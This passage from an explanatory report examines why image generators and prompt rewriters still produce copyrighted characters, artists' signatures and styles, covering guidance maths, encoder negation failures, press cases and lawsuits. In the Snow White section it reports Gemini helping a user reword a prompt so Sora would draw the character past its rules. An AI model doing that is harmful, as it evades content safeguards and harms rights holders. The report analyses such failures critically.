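In practice, guidance only approximates this formula. A generator makes an image in many small steps, and following the formula's direction at each step doesn't guarantee that the final images will have the mix the formula specifies. *What does guidance do?* (2024) describes a simple case, worked out by Bradley and Nakkiran, in which guidance provably produces a different mix.

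Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived the exact correction for samplers that add no fresh noise along the way. It multiplies the idealised result by

exp(−½ × *w* × (*w* − 1) × *D*)

*D* adds up how much the two predictions differed on the way to the image, and images with a high *D* become rarer. At *w* = 1 the correction disappears. At 7.5 *D* is multiplied by about 24, so the formula is least reliable at the setting where it gives 65 percent. The true figure could be higher or lower, depending on whether the predictions differ more on the way to the famous character than on the way to anyone else. Jiang and Ma checked their result on a toy problem with known answers, and the samples matched it closely.

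Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, used a different simplified model, in which the prediction without a prompt is cruder than the prediction with one. They think this is closer to real generators, which make poor pictures without a prompt. In their model, guidance exaggerates the features that distinguish each kind of picture. It also concentrates the results around the picture the generator would make if its starting noise were zero, but only up to a limit, so some variety always remains. They found both effects in large image generators.

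Their work supports the general claim that guidance reduces variety and strengthens distinctive features. It doesn't show that the picture guidance favours will be of the famous character. A direct test would be to run the same rewritten prompts at several guidance scales and count how often the character appears.

High guidance isn't necessary for a strong default. Peinl's job pictures came from a model running at a guidance scale of only 0.5, which shouldn't exaggerate the prompt at all. However, developers usually train fast models like this one to copy a slower model, which may have used guidance, so guidance may still have contributed to the default.

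### The same example with a negative prompt

If the service puts the character's name in the negative prompt, the name replaces the blank in the second slot, and the formula becomes

p(image) × p(words | image)^*w* ÷ p(name | image)^(*w* − 1)

Suppose the name fits the character's images 100 times as well as it fits other images (again an invented number). At *w* = 7.5, the rewritten words still multiply the odds of the character appearing by 181, but the negative prompt divides them by 100^6.5, or 10 trillion. The character should appear in about one picture in five trillion.

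In the experiment by He and colleagues, 7.67 of the fifty characters still appeared when the prompt was rewritten and the character's name was used as the negative prompt. The formula can account for some of these if the generator only weakly associates the name with the character. If the name fits the character's images only 1.5 times as well as other images, the formula predicts a share of 12 percent. Adding keywords should help in such cases, and it did. But a generator that can't connect a character with its name probably can't draw that character reliably from a description either, so weak associations are unlikely to explain most of the failures.

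The rest must have other causes. The negative prompt may take effect too late, as Ban and colleagues observed with glasses. The correction Jiang and Ma found also applies here, because their result allows any text in the second slot. The AI judge may also have counted a few lookalikes.

### How text encoders represent "no"

The guidance formula works only if the encoder represents the prompt's meaning correctly. On many systems, the encoder fails to capture the "not" in "a plumber, not Mario". This explains much of why explicitly prohibiting something can make it appear in the image, but not why Mario still appears when a rewritten prompt contains neither his name nor a negation.

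The best evidence comes from CLIP, the encoder in many older generators, which can also score how well a sentence fits a picture. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a set of about 79,000 test items. In one task, the model chooses the true description of a picture from four sentences. On a standard set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82 percent of the time when the right answer said what the picture included, but only 3 percent of the time when it said what the picture did not include.

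CLIP scores below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so something is biasing it towards the wrong answer. For a photograph of a dog, the true sentence might be "This image does not include a cat", and one of the false ones "This image does not include a dog". A model that matches nouns without accounting for "not" will choose the second sentence. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models often made this kind of mistake. Larger versions of CLIP did no better, nor did SigLIP and AIMV2, two newer models of the same general type.

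Encoders probably handle negation poorly because of their training data. People write captions about what they can see, and *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7 percent of captions contain negation. An encoder can therefore match pictures to captions very well without learning what "no" means.

Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, examined where the negation gets lost. They had CLIP rank photographs by how well each matched "a dog", then "no dog", and did the same for other objects. The two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94, when they should have been roughly opposite. Given one photograph with the object and one without it, CLIP gave the one without the object the higher score for "no X" only 11.2 percent of the time. Five versions of CLIP with extra training on negation or sentence structure did so between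 9.3 and 19.0 percent of the time.

The encoder hadn't lost the negation entirely. Alshehri and colleagues split the vector for "no dog" into a part that points the same way as "a dog" and a remainder:

score for "no dog" = score from the dog part + score from the remainder

Suppose the dog part adds 0.28 to the score of a photograph with a dog and 0.20 to one without, and the remainder adds 0.01 and 0.03 (invented numbers). The remainder is higher for the correct photograph, the one without a dog, but the totals are 0.29 and 0.23, so the photograph with the dog still scores higher. In the real data, the remainder was usually higher for the correct photograph, and when the researchers amplified it, the share of correct comparisons rose from 12 to about 66 percent. For "neither A nor B", however, the remainder was higher for the wrong photograph, so amplifying it didn't help.

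These tests measure how well text and images are matched, but an image generator doesn't choose pictures by their CLIP score. It receives the encoder's numbers for each word and could in principle learn to use the faint trace of "no" in them. But it learns from the same kind of captions, which do little to teach it that.

This may be why better encoders have had mixed results in generators. Elfatairy and colleagues put an encoder trained on negation into Stable Diffusion 1.5, and it made almost no difference. They point out that the generator also has to be able to act on the distinction between "red" and "not red". *SpaceVLM* (2025) removes the unwanted concept from CLIP's output and reports a much better result, with up to 37 percent higher accuracy on 107 negated prompts. But that test used an older type of generator, which takes one vector for the whole prompt. Diffusion models such as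 Stable Diffusion take a vector for each word, and the paper leaves those models for future work.

### Whether language-model encoders do better

Many newer generators read prompts with a large language model instead of CLIP, or alongside it. The benchmark by Elfatairy and colleagues gives little sign that these generators handle "no" better, even though language models handle it much better in ordinary text. The table shows how often a picture passed when the prompt requested one property or relation and when it excluded one.

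| Generator | Text encoder | One thing requested | One thing excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 36.1% | 44.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP and T5 | 57.9% | 47.5% |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| FLUX.2 (small version) | Qwen3 | 72.8% | 29.0% |
| FLUX.2 (large version) | Mistral | 76.3% | 42.6% |

The three generators at the bottom, which use recent language models as encoders, are far better at drawing what the prompt requests, but none of them beats Stable Diffusion 1.5 at leaving something out. The old model probably leaves out many excluded things by luck, since it also fails to draw most of what it is asked for, but the newer encoders clearly haven't solved the problem.

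Gautam and colleagues found that Qwen-Image responded more strongly than Stable Diffusion 3.5 to opposites, such as "dirty" for "clean", scoring 0.051 to 0.030 on their scale of negation sensitivity. With "no" and "not", the two models scored almost the same, at 0.011 and 0.012. A better text encoder may therefore help when the prompt describes what should appear instead, but do little when it only says what to leave out.

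In tests by Park and colleagues, image models that use a language model to read prompts did not consistently handle negation better. Stable Diffusion XL has two CLIP encoders, while Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 also use the language model T5, as *Know "No" Better* (2025) explains. Stable Diffusion XL scored higher than the other two on prompts with "without" (0.405, against 0.250 for each) but lower on prompts with "no" (0.432, against 0.762).

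These generators also differ in size, training data and design, so none of the comparisons isolates the effect of the encoder. Isolating it would require training the same generator twice on the same pictures, once with CLIP as the encoder and once with a language model.

### Adding is easier than removing

Rewriting changes pictures substantially when its purpose is to add something. Peinl had ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral rewrite 41 prompts, then used three image generators to make 2,460 pictures from the originals and the rewrites. For the job prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of people who weren't white rose from 25.4 percent to between 47.5 and 56.9 percent, depending on the language model. With the original prompts, twelve job titles produced only men or only women. That number fell to zero with Claude's rewrites, one with ChatGPT's, two with Mistral's and seven with Llama's.

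The successful rewrites named visible traits. Prompts that merely asked for diversity did worse, partly because a picture of one person can't be diverse.

The guidance formula suggests why adding details to a prompt works better than deleting cues. At best, deletion makes the prompt fit a famous character no better than it fits anyone else, so the character appears as often as he would by default. That is good enough if the default is 1 percent, but if Mario makes up 90 percent of video-game plumbers, he still appears in 90 percent of the pictures. Adding "a tall woman with grey hair" makes the prompt fit Mario badly, so guidance makes him less likely to appear.

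Peinl didn't test removal, so the study can't show that adding something is easier than removing it. Elfatairy and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. In prompts that requested one thing and excluded another, the exclusion caused 43 percent of the failures and the request caused 26 percent, even though a picture can satisfy an exclusion by accident.

Adding details to a prompt doesn't always work either. When a rewriter asked for a ballet dancer with a prosthetic leg, the version of Stable Diffusion XL that Peinl used drew two healthy legs. When asked for a doctor in a wheelchair, older models tended to put the patient in it. The study's results are also based on four pictures per prompt, and AI models did most of the counting.

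### The comparison with thought suppression

In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students to say aloud whatever came to mind while trying not to think of a white bear. The students kept thinking of it. When the researchers then told them to think of the bear, they thought of it more often than students who had been free to do so from the start. Wegner later proposed that suppression involves two processes. One looks for something else to think about, and the other checks whether the unwanted thought has returned. This checking keeps the thought active.

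Image generators show a superficially similar pattern. Huang and colleagues found that, in open models, an unlikely object appeared far more often when the prompt prohibited it than when the prompt didn't mention it.

The mechanism is different, though. In a standard diffusion model, the noun reaches the generator at nearly full strength and the "no" has little effect, so a prohibition acts like a slightly weakened request. The model has no process that checks for the unwanted object and accidentally keeps it active.

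Wegner's students thought of the bear more after suppressing it than other students did when simply asked to think of it. Generators, however, very rarely draw something only when told not to. Human raters found this in 3 of 600 cases in the study by Gautam and colleagues. A looser measure, which counts any pair where the excluded object scored at least 0.1 higher than the requested one, gave 4.2 to 8.3 percent, but some of those differences are probably noise. Generators also show no rebound once the prohibition ends, because they carry nothing over from one picture to the next unless the system puts the earlier conversation back into the prompt.

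The comparison also doesn't fit implicit avoidance. A prompt for "a video-game plumber" contains no instruction to suppress anything. It is closer to a word-association game, in which many people would also answer "Mario". A service can also delete any mention of the unwanted concept before the prompt reaches the generator, an option Wegner's students didn't have with the white bear.

### An experiment to separate the two causes

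To tell retained cues from default associations, an experimenter would have to vary them independently. A useful dividing line is what the request requires. A rewriter has to keep the general thing the user asked for, here a video-game plumber, but it can cut features of Mario's appearance. Four prompts cover the combinations, with invented results:

| Prompt | General phrase | Cues | Mario appears |
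|---|---|---|---|
| A video-game plumber with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls | Yes | Yes | 70% |
| A video-game plumber in a tiled kitchen with soft morning light | Yes | No | 40% |
| A man with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls | No | Yes | 35% |
| A man in a tiled kitchen with soft morning light | No | No | 1% |

In this case, cutting the cues would lower the rate from 70 to 40 percent, and the remaining 40 percent would come almost entirely from the default association. If the second prompt produced Mario only 5 percent of the time, retained cues would be the main problem, and a more careful rewriter could fix it. The kitchen and the light are included to keep the prompts similar in length, because Chiba-Okabe and Su found that a short phrase such as "an Italian plumber" can produce an image closer to Mario than a longer description does.

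A fifth prompt should ask for a video-game plumber who is tall and clean-shaven and wears a grey uniform, to test whether added details can override the default association with Mario. If Mario nearly disappears from the images, adding details is effective even though deleting words was not.

The experimenter should use the same random seeds for all five prompts, leave the negative prompt empty, and repeat the test at several guidance scales. At *w* = 1, a default that comes from the training captions should still appear, but any part that guidance adds should disappear. The test needs many characters, including obscure ones, and human judges who don't know which prompt produced each picture. A Picasso version would use "a cubist painting of a cat" instead of the video-game plumber, and the judges would look for the doubled face instead of the red cap. They would also need to see cats painted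 in Braque's style.

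## Reports from users, journalists and courts

People outside the companies usually see only the prompt they typed and the image that came back. They can't see how a rewriter changed the prompt, or turn the rewriter off to compare results. But their reports cover the newest services, and some are about living artists, whom most of the experiments left out.

### Signatures on imitation New Yorker cartoons

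In August 2026, a ChatGPT-generated cartoon of the country singer Dolly Parton and the actor Tim Curry entering heaven arm in arm drew tens of thousands of likes and shares. Both had died that month. The cartoon carried the signature "BLOPER", which Brendan Loper uses on his cartoons for *The New Yorker*, and strangers wrote to ask him whether it was his. According to TechSpot's *ChatGPT keeps signing fake New Yorker cartoons with real artists' names*, the Parton fan who first posted the picture had asked for "a New Yorker-style cartoon", a phrase that names the magazine but no artist.

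A stranger had already told Loper in the spring that ChatGPT was reproducing his pen name, and over the summer he found more examples on a Reddit forum. Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab, which reports on journalism, then investigated. The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists’ Styles* (2026) quotes Deck's findings at length. He found dozens of online pictures with the signatures of other contributors, including Emily Flake and Harry Bliss. In his own tests, ChatGPT added the signatures of George Booth, Liza Donnelly, Ellis Rosen and Saul Steinberg. Deck documented more than 15 cartoonists in all.

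A signature is unusually clear evidence. A style score can't easily separate Monet from Sisley, but nobody else signs cartoons "BLOPER". A generator is very unlikely to produce those letters by chance, so it must have learned to connect them with this kind of cartoon.

The signature doesn't prove that the drawing looks like Loper's, though. Cartoons in the magazine usually have a signature near the edge, and *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well* (May, 2026) describes "BLOPER" in the bottom right corner of the Parton cartoon. The generator may have learned to put a name there and used a familiar one, while the drawing itself mixed the styles of many contributors. To find out, someone would have to show the drawings without signatures to people who know the cartoonists' work and ask who drew each one.

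Naming only a group can be enough to bring one of its artists into an image, as with Studio Ghibli and Miyazaki. Here, the request mentioned only the magazine, and the picture carried one cartoonist's mark.

OpenAI declined to explain how its models learned the signatures. Condé Nast, the magazine's owner, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024, but a spokesperson for the magazine told Nieman Lab that it had never allowed any developer to train language models on its cartoons.

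After Nieman Lab contacted OpenAI, ChatGPT began to show a warning for New Yorker-style requests. The A.V. Club's *AI has come for comics on stage and in The New Yorker* quotes it: "This prompt may violate our guardrails concerning similarity to third-party content." But TechSpot notes that ChatGPT was still signing some "generic cartoons" with real names when Nieman Lab published its report. If those requests didn't mention the magazine, the signatures came from a default association with cartoons in general, and deleting "New Yorker" from a prompt wouldn't reliably remove them.

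Checking the finished image might handle signatures better than rewriting the prompt. A program that reads text in images could compare any name in the corner with a list of working cartoonists, or the service could erase the signature. That would stop the false attribution but not any imitation of the drawing style.

### The Gruffalo and the dragon Kokosnuss

The Gruffalo is a monster from a 1999 picture book written by Julia Donaldson and illustrated by Axel Scheffler. In early summer 2026, people sent Scheffler pictures that ChatGPT had made of the Gruffalo at a funfair, in a water park and at the Oktoberfest. Scheffler told the newspaper site Zeit Online that the figure was clearly his and that only the backgrounds looked quite different from how he draws them (quoted in Schäfer, *Urheberrechtsverletzungen*).

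By his account, ChatGPT reproduced the character but not his way of drawing a scene. These pictures might therefore have scored low on a measure of style, even though readers of the book would easily have recognised the monster. A service has to check for characters and styles separately, since either can appear without the other.

Journalists then tried it themselves and got a Gruffalo from ChatGPT within a minute, using a simple prompt. When they asked for Kokosnuss, a little dragon from a series of German children's books by Ingo Siegner, ChatGPT refused and cited "specific restrictions". Siegner and his publisher had already sued OpenAI, so the company may have added a block for that character. Schäfer doesn't give the wording of the Gruffalo prompt. If it contained the name, the test shows that ChatGPT had no effective protection for the Gruffalo, but reveals little about what happens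 when a rewriter removes a name.

ChatGPT blocked the dragon Kokosnuss but drew the Gruffalo, which suggests that protection in ChatGPT depended on which character the user asked for. Fame alone doesn't explain the difference, because the Gruffalo is far better known internationally.

### A rewritten Snow White

MediaPost's *snow white and the seven prompts* includes the full text of a rewritten prompt, which most reports lack. The writer wanted a satirical picture of Snow White. Google's Gemini suggested going back to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, with a prompt that would evoke the character without breaking the rules. The prompt described a "tired, generic fairytale princess" in a magical forest, wearing a tattered blue and yellow dress and rudely shooing away woodland creatures in front of a castle with a "SOLD" sign.

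The rewritten prompt drops Snow White's name, black hair, red bow, apple and dwarfs, but it keeps the colours of Disney's costume, the forest and the animals. Calling the princess "generic" doesn't undo those cues, because the generator has to dress her in something and the prompt specifies Snow White's dress. Giving her red hair and a green coat would have protected Disney better, but it would have spoiled the satire, which depends on people recognising her.

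In this case, a rival company's chatbot rewrote the prompt at the user's request. An outside chatbot isn't instructed to describe a different character, so its rewrites may keep more cues to the original character than those in He and colleagues' test of a commercial rewriter.

Gemini also told the writer that its ability to draw Disney material had "highly likely" been disabled because of a legal threat. Users often quote explanations like this, but a chatbot may have no information about the safeguards around it, and Gemini's wording suggests that this explanation was a guess.

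### The lawsuits

Disney and Universal sued the image service Midjourney over their characters in June 2025, and Warner Bros. did the same a few months later. In Germany, publishers have sued OpenAI over characters from children's books. The table gives the status of these cases as of October 2026.

| Dispute | Characters | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. against Midjourney | Bart Simpson, Darth Vader and many others | The sides were exchanging evidence |
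| Penguin Random House and Ingo Siegner against OpenAI | Kokosnuss | The Munich court had set a hearing for 8 March 2027 |
| Carlsen, Marc-Uwe Kling and Astrid Henn against OpenAI | The NEINhorn | The court was still serving the complaint on OpenAI |
| Axel Scheffler | The Gruffalo | He was considering a suit but had not filed one |

Midjourney defends its training on copyrighted pictures as fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. It also wants to show that the studios use AI in the same way. Earlier in 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their AI use but found Midjourney's broader requests irrelevant or privileged, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. The order covered only AI use that led to images and videos for consumers. In July Midjourney asked the court to lift that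 limit.

Сизов (2026), in *Midjourney*, a Ukrainian report on the July filing, says Midjourney also demanded every prompt the studios had typed into its service and every result, including prompts that produced no infringing picture. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, had earlier called Midjourney's requests a fishing expedition. He said the studios only wanted to stop Midjourney copying their films and shows, not to close it down.

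Midjourney has an obvious interest in the demand, but the request is also scientifically reasonable. Suppose the studios' staff typed 1,000 prompts and 50 produced pictures of their characters (invented numbers). A complaint that contained only those 50 would be accurate but would not show how often the service produced a character.

On 29 September, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved an agreement on how Midjourney must hand over its training data. Midjourney must copy all the images and videos used for versions 4 to 8 of its model into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026).

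If the data includes captions, it could help fill the gap left by He and colleagues' keyword counts. An expert could work out what share of the pictures captioned "superhero" show Batman, then test how often Midjourney draws him when given that word as a prompt. But the studios have little reason to publish such a count unless it helps their case, and court rules may keep the data confidential.

### The NEINhorn and characters nobody mentioned

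The NEINhorn, named from the German words for "no" and "unicorn", is a unicorn that says no to everything. Its publisher, Carlsen, announced a lawsuit against OpenAI on 19 August 2026, together with the author and the illustrator. ZDFheute's *Rechte verletzt? "NEINhorn"-Verlag Carlsen klagt gegen OpenAI* reports Carlsen's claim that the simplest inputs lead ChatGPT to write NEINhorn stories, with illustrations that are hard to tell from the originals. ChatGPT also allegedly offers complete print layouts with a cover, a false order number and Carlsen's logo.

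Januschewsky (2026), in *Carlsen gegen OpenAI*, gives the example prompt "Write me a new story about the NEINhorn" (in German). This prompt names the character, so it doesn't test implicit avoidance.

Carlsen also alleges that ChatGPT suggests further stories and pictures unprompted, and that these include other characters and settings from the series that no one had mentioned. The NEINhorn's name is a strong cue for its companions, but if Carlsen is right, a filter that checked the user's request only for the companions' names would miss them.

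If the allegation is correct, it is also unclear which part of ChatGPT added the companions. If its language model has information about the NEINhorn books, it may have put the other characters into the image prompt, by name or by description. In that case, rewriting the prompt added protected characters instead of removing them. If the image prompt named only the NEINhorn, the image generator must have added the others. Someone with access to that prompt could quickly determine which happened.

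OpenAI denies infringement in the Kokosnuss case, in a reply of more than 100 pages. Its main technical argument, as Schäfer summarises it, is that language models learn patterns and use them to create new content. OpenAI says the models don't store works as a database does and aren't designed to reproduce them identically. Penguin Random House answers that a close likeness from a simple prompt indicates that the model has memorised the originals.

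The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. A model can learn the pattern "Kokosnuss" exactly enough to draw him at the seaside, in a pose that appears in no book. That picture isn't a stored copy, but it still shows Kokosnuss. Evidence that the generator never reproduces a training image would therefore not rebut a complaint about the character.

### Why the law protects a character more readily than a style

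Copyright protects the particular way someone has expressed an idea, but not the idea itself. The US Copyright Act explicitly excludes ideas, methods and concepts. An artist's style is mostly a collection of methods, such as how thickly to apply paint, which colours to put together and how far to flatten a face. Picasso's heirs can object to a copy of one of his paintings, but anyone may paint a new picture of a cat in angular planes.

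A character is more specific. The federal appeals court that covers California, where the studios sued Midjourney, set out a three-part test in a 2015 case about replicas of the Batmobile, Batman's car. To have its own copyright protection, a character must

- have physical as well as conceptual qualities
- be recognisable as the same character wherever it appears
- be especially distinctive and contain some unique elements of expression.

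The Batmobile passed the test, although it has changed shape many times. "A plumber with a moustache" would presumably fail the third part, since many people could have invented him. Mario's fixed combination of cap, overalls, gloves and face is a much better candidate.

The features that make a character easy to protect also make it easy for a generator to learn. Schäfer notes that the Gruffalo has looked largely the same around the world since 1999. That consistency would help Scheffler under the American test, but it also means that a generator trained on pictures of the Gruffalo has learned from many similar images. German and British courts would apply their own rules, but they too distinguish a specific creation from a general drawing style.

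The line between style and expression isn't always clear. A prompt for an artist's style may produce a picture that closely follows one of the artist's works, with the same figures in the same arrangement, and calling this "style" wouldn't make it lawful. A signature raises a separate issue because it indicates who made the picture. Loper could have a complaint about the use of his name even if the drawing copied nothing.

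A rewriter written to satisfy copyright law would therefore need to change a requested character's design until the result was a different character, but it could often leave a requested style alone. A rule against imitating living artists, such as OpenAI's, goes further than copyright generally requires, which may be one reason companies' rules differ.

### Whether intent matters

Under American law, a picture of Mario can infringe copyright even if the person who typed "videogame, plumber" wasn't thinking of him. Intent mainly affects the damages. In 1976 a judge found that George Harrison had copied the tune of an earlier hit in "My Sweet Lord", probably without realising it. Creating the same thing independently is a defence, but a company that trained its generator on pictures of Mario would find that hard to argue.

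It is less clear who made the copy when a user writes the request and a company's model generates the image. If the user made it, the company may still be liable for contributing to the infringement, but its intent then matters much more. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court limited this secondary liability for internet service providers. Midjourney then asked the California court to narrow the studios' case. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios replied that Midjourney had misread the ruling and that claims are still allowed against companies that intentionally promote infringement.

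A company whose rewriter replaces protected names with descriptions of different characters could cite this as evidence that it tried to prevent infringement. The argument is weaker if the rewriter merely describes the same character. The rewritten prompts could even count against the company. If a user asked for "a plumber" and the rewriter added the red cap and blue overalls, the company's own software supplied the incriminating details.

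TechRadar's *The Gruffalo's illustrator is 'seriously considering' suing AI companies*, which introduces a test of ChatGPT and Gemini, distinguishes between using copyrighted pictures for training and producing a recognisable character. Rewriting a prompt can affect only the picture produced, which a court could object to even if it found the training lawful.

### How much a single case can prove

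One signed cartoon disproves a claim that ChatGPT never adds a real artist's signature, but it can't show how often this happens. People choose striking pictures to post, and nobody has a reason to write to Scheffler about a monster they don't recognize. Repeated attempts add to this selection bias. If a prompt produces a character in 5 percent of pictures, a tester who makes 20 has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one with the character.

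The scale of these services adds to the difficulty. Suppose users make a million requests that could bring up a protected character, and rewriting keeps it out in 99.9 percent of cases (these numbers are also invented). The remaining 1,000 failures would be enough to fill a forum and lead to several lawsuits. Rewriting that worked only half the time would also fill the forum, so a reader of the forum couldn't tell which service's rewriting worked better.

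A failure also doesn't show which part of the system was responsible. Any of three things could have produced the Parton cartoon. ChatGPT's language model may have passed "New Yorker-style" to the image generator unchanged, which would mean that no avoidance took place. It may have replaced the phrase with a description, such as a single-panel ink drawing with a caption, which would mean that avoidance failed. It may also have added a request for a signature, since cartoons in the magazine have them, which would mean that the rewriting created the problem.

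The typed request can also be incomplete evidence. ChatGPT works through conversation, so an earlier message or an uploaded picture may have named the artist, and quoting only the last request wouldn't reveal this. Schäfer's "simple prompt" and Carlsen's "simplest inputs" are even less informative, because both phrases could describe a request with or without the character's name.

Some of these gaps are easy to fill. A journalist could publish the whole conversation, the date, the version of the service and every picture, including the unremarkable ones. If a service returns the rewritten prompt, as Imagen does, a tester can also check whether it still contains the name. The date matters because companies change their systems in response to complaints, so a test that succeeded in September may have failed if repeated in November. ChatGPT's refusal to draw Kokosnuss and its warning about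 New Yorker cartoons are both examples of such changes.

Outsiders can't count how often rewriting a prompt has kept an artist, person or character out of an image. A user who asks for Mario and gets an unfamiliar plumber can't tell from the picture whether a rewriter changed the prompt, the generator ignored it or a check rejected an earlier attempt. The companies could count these cases from their own records of requests, rewritten prompts and blocked images.
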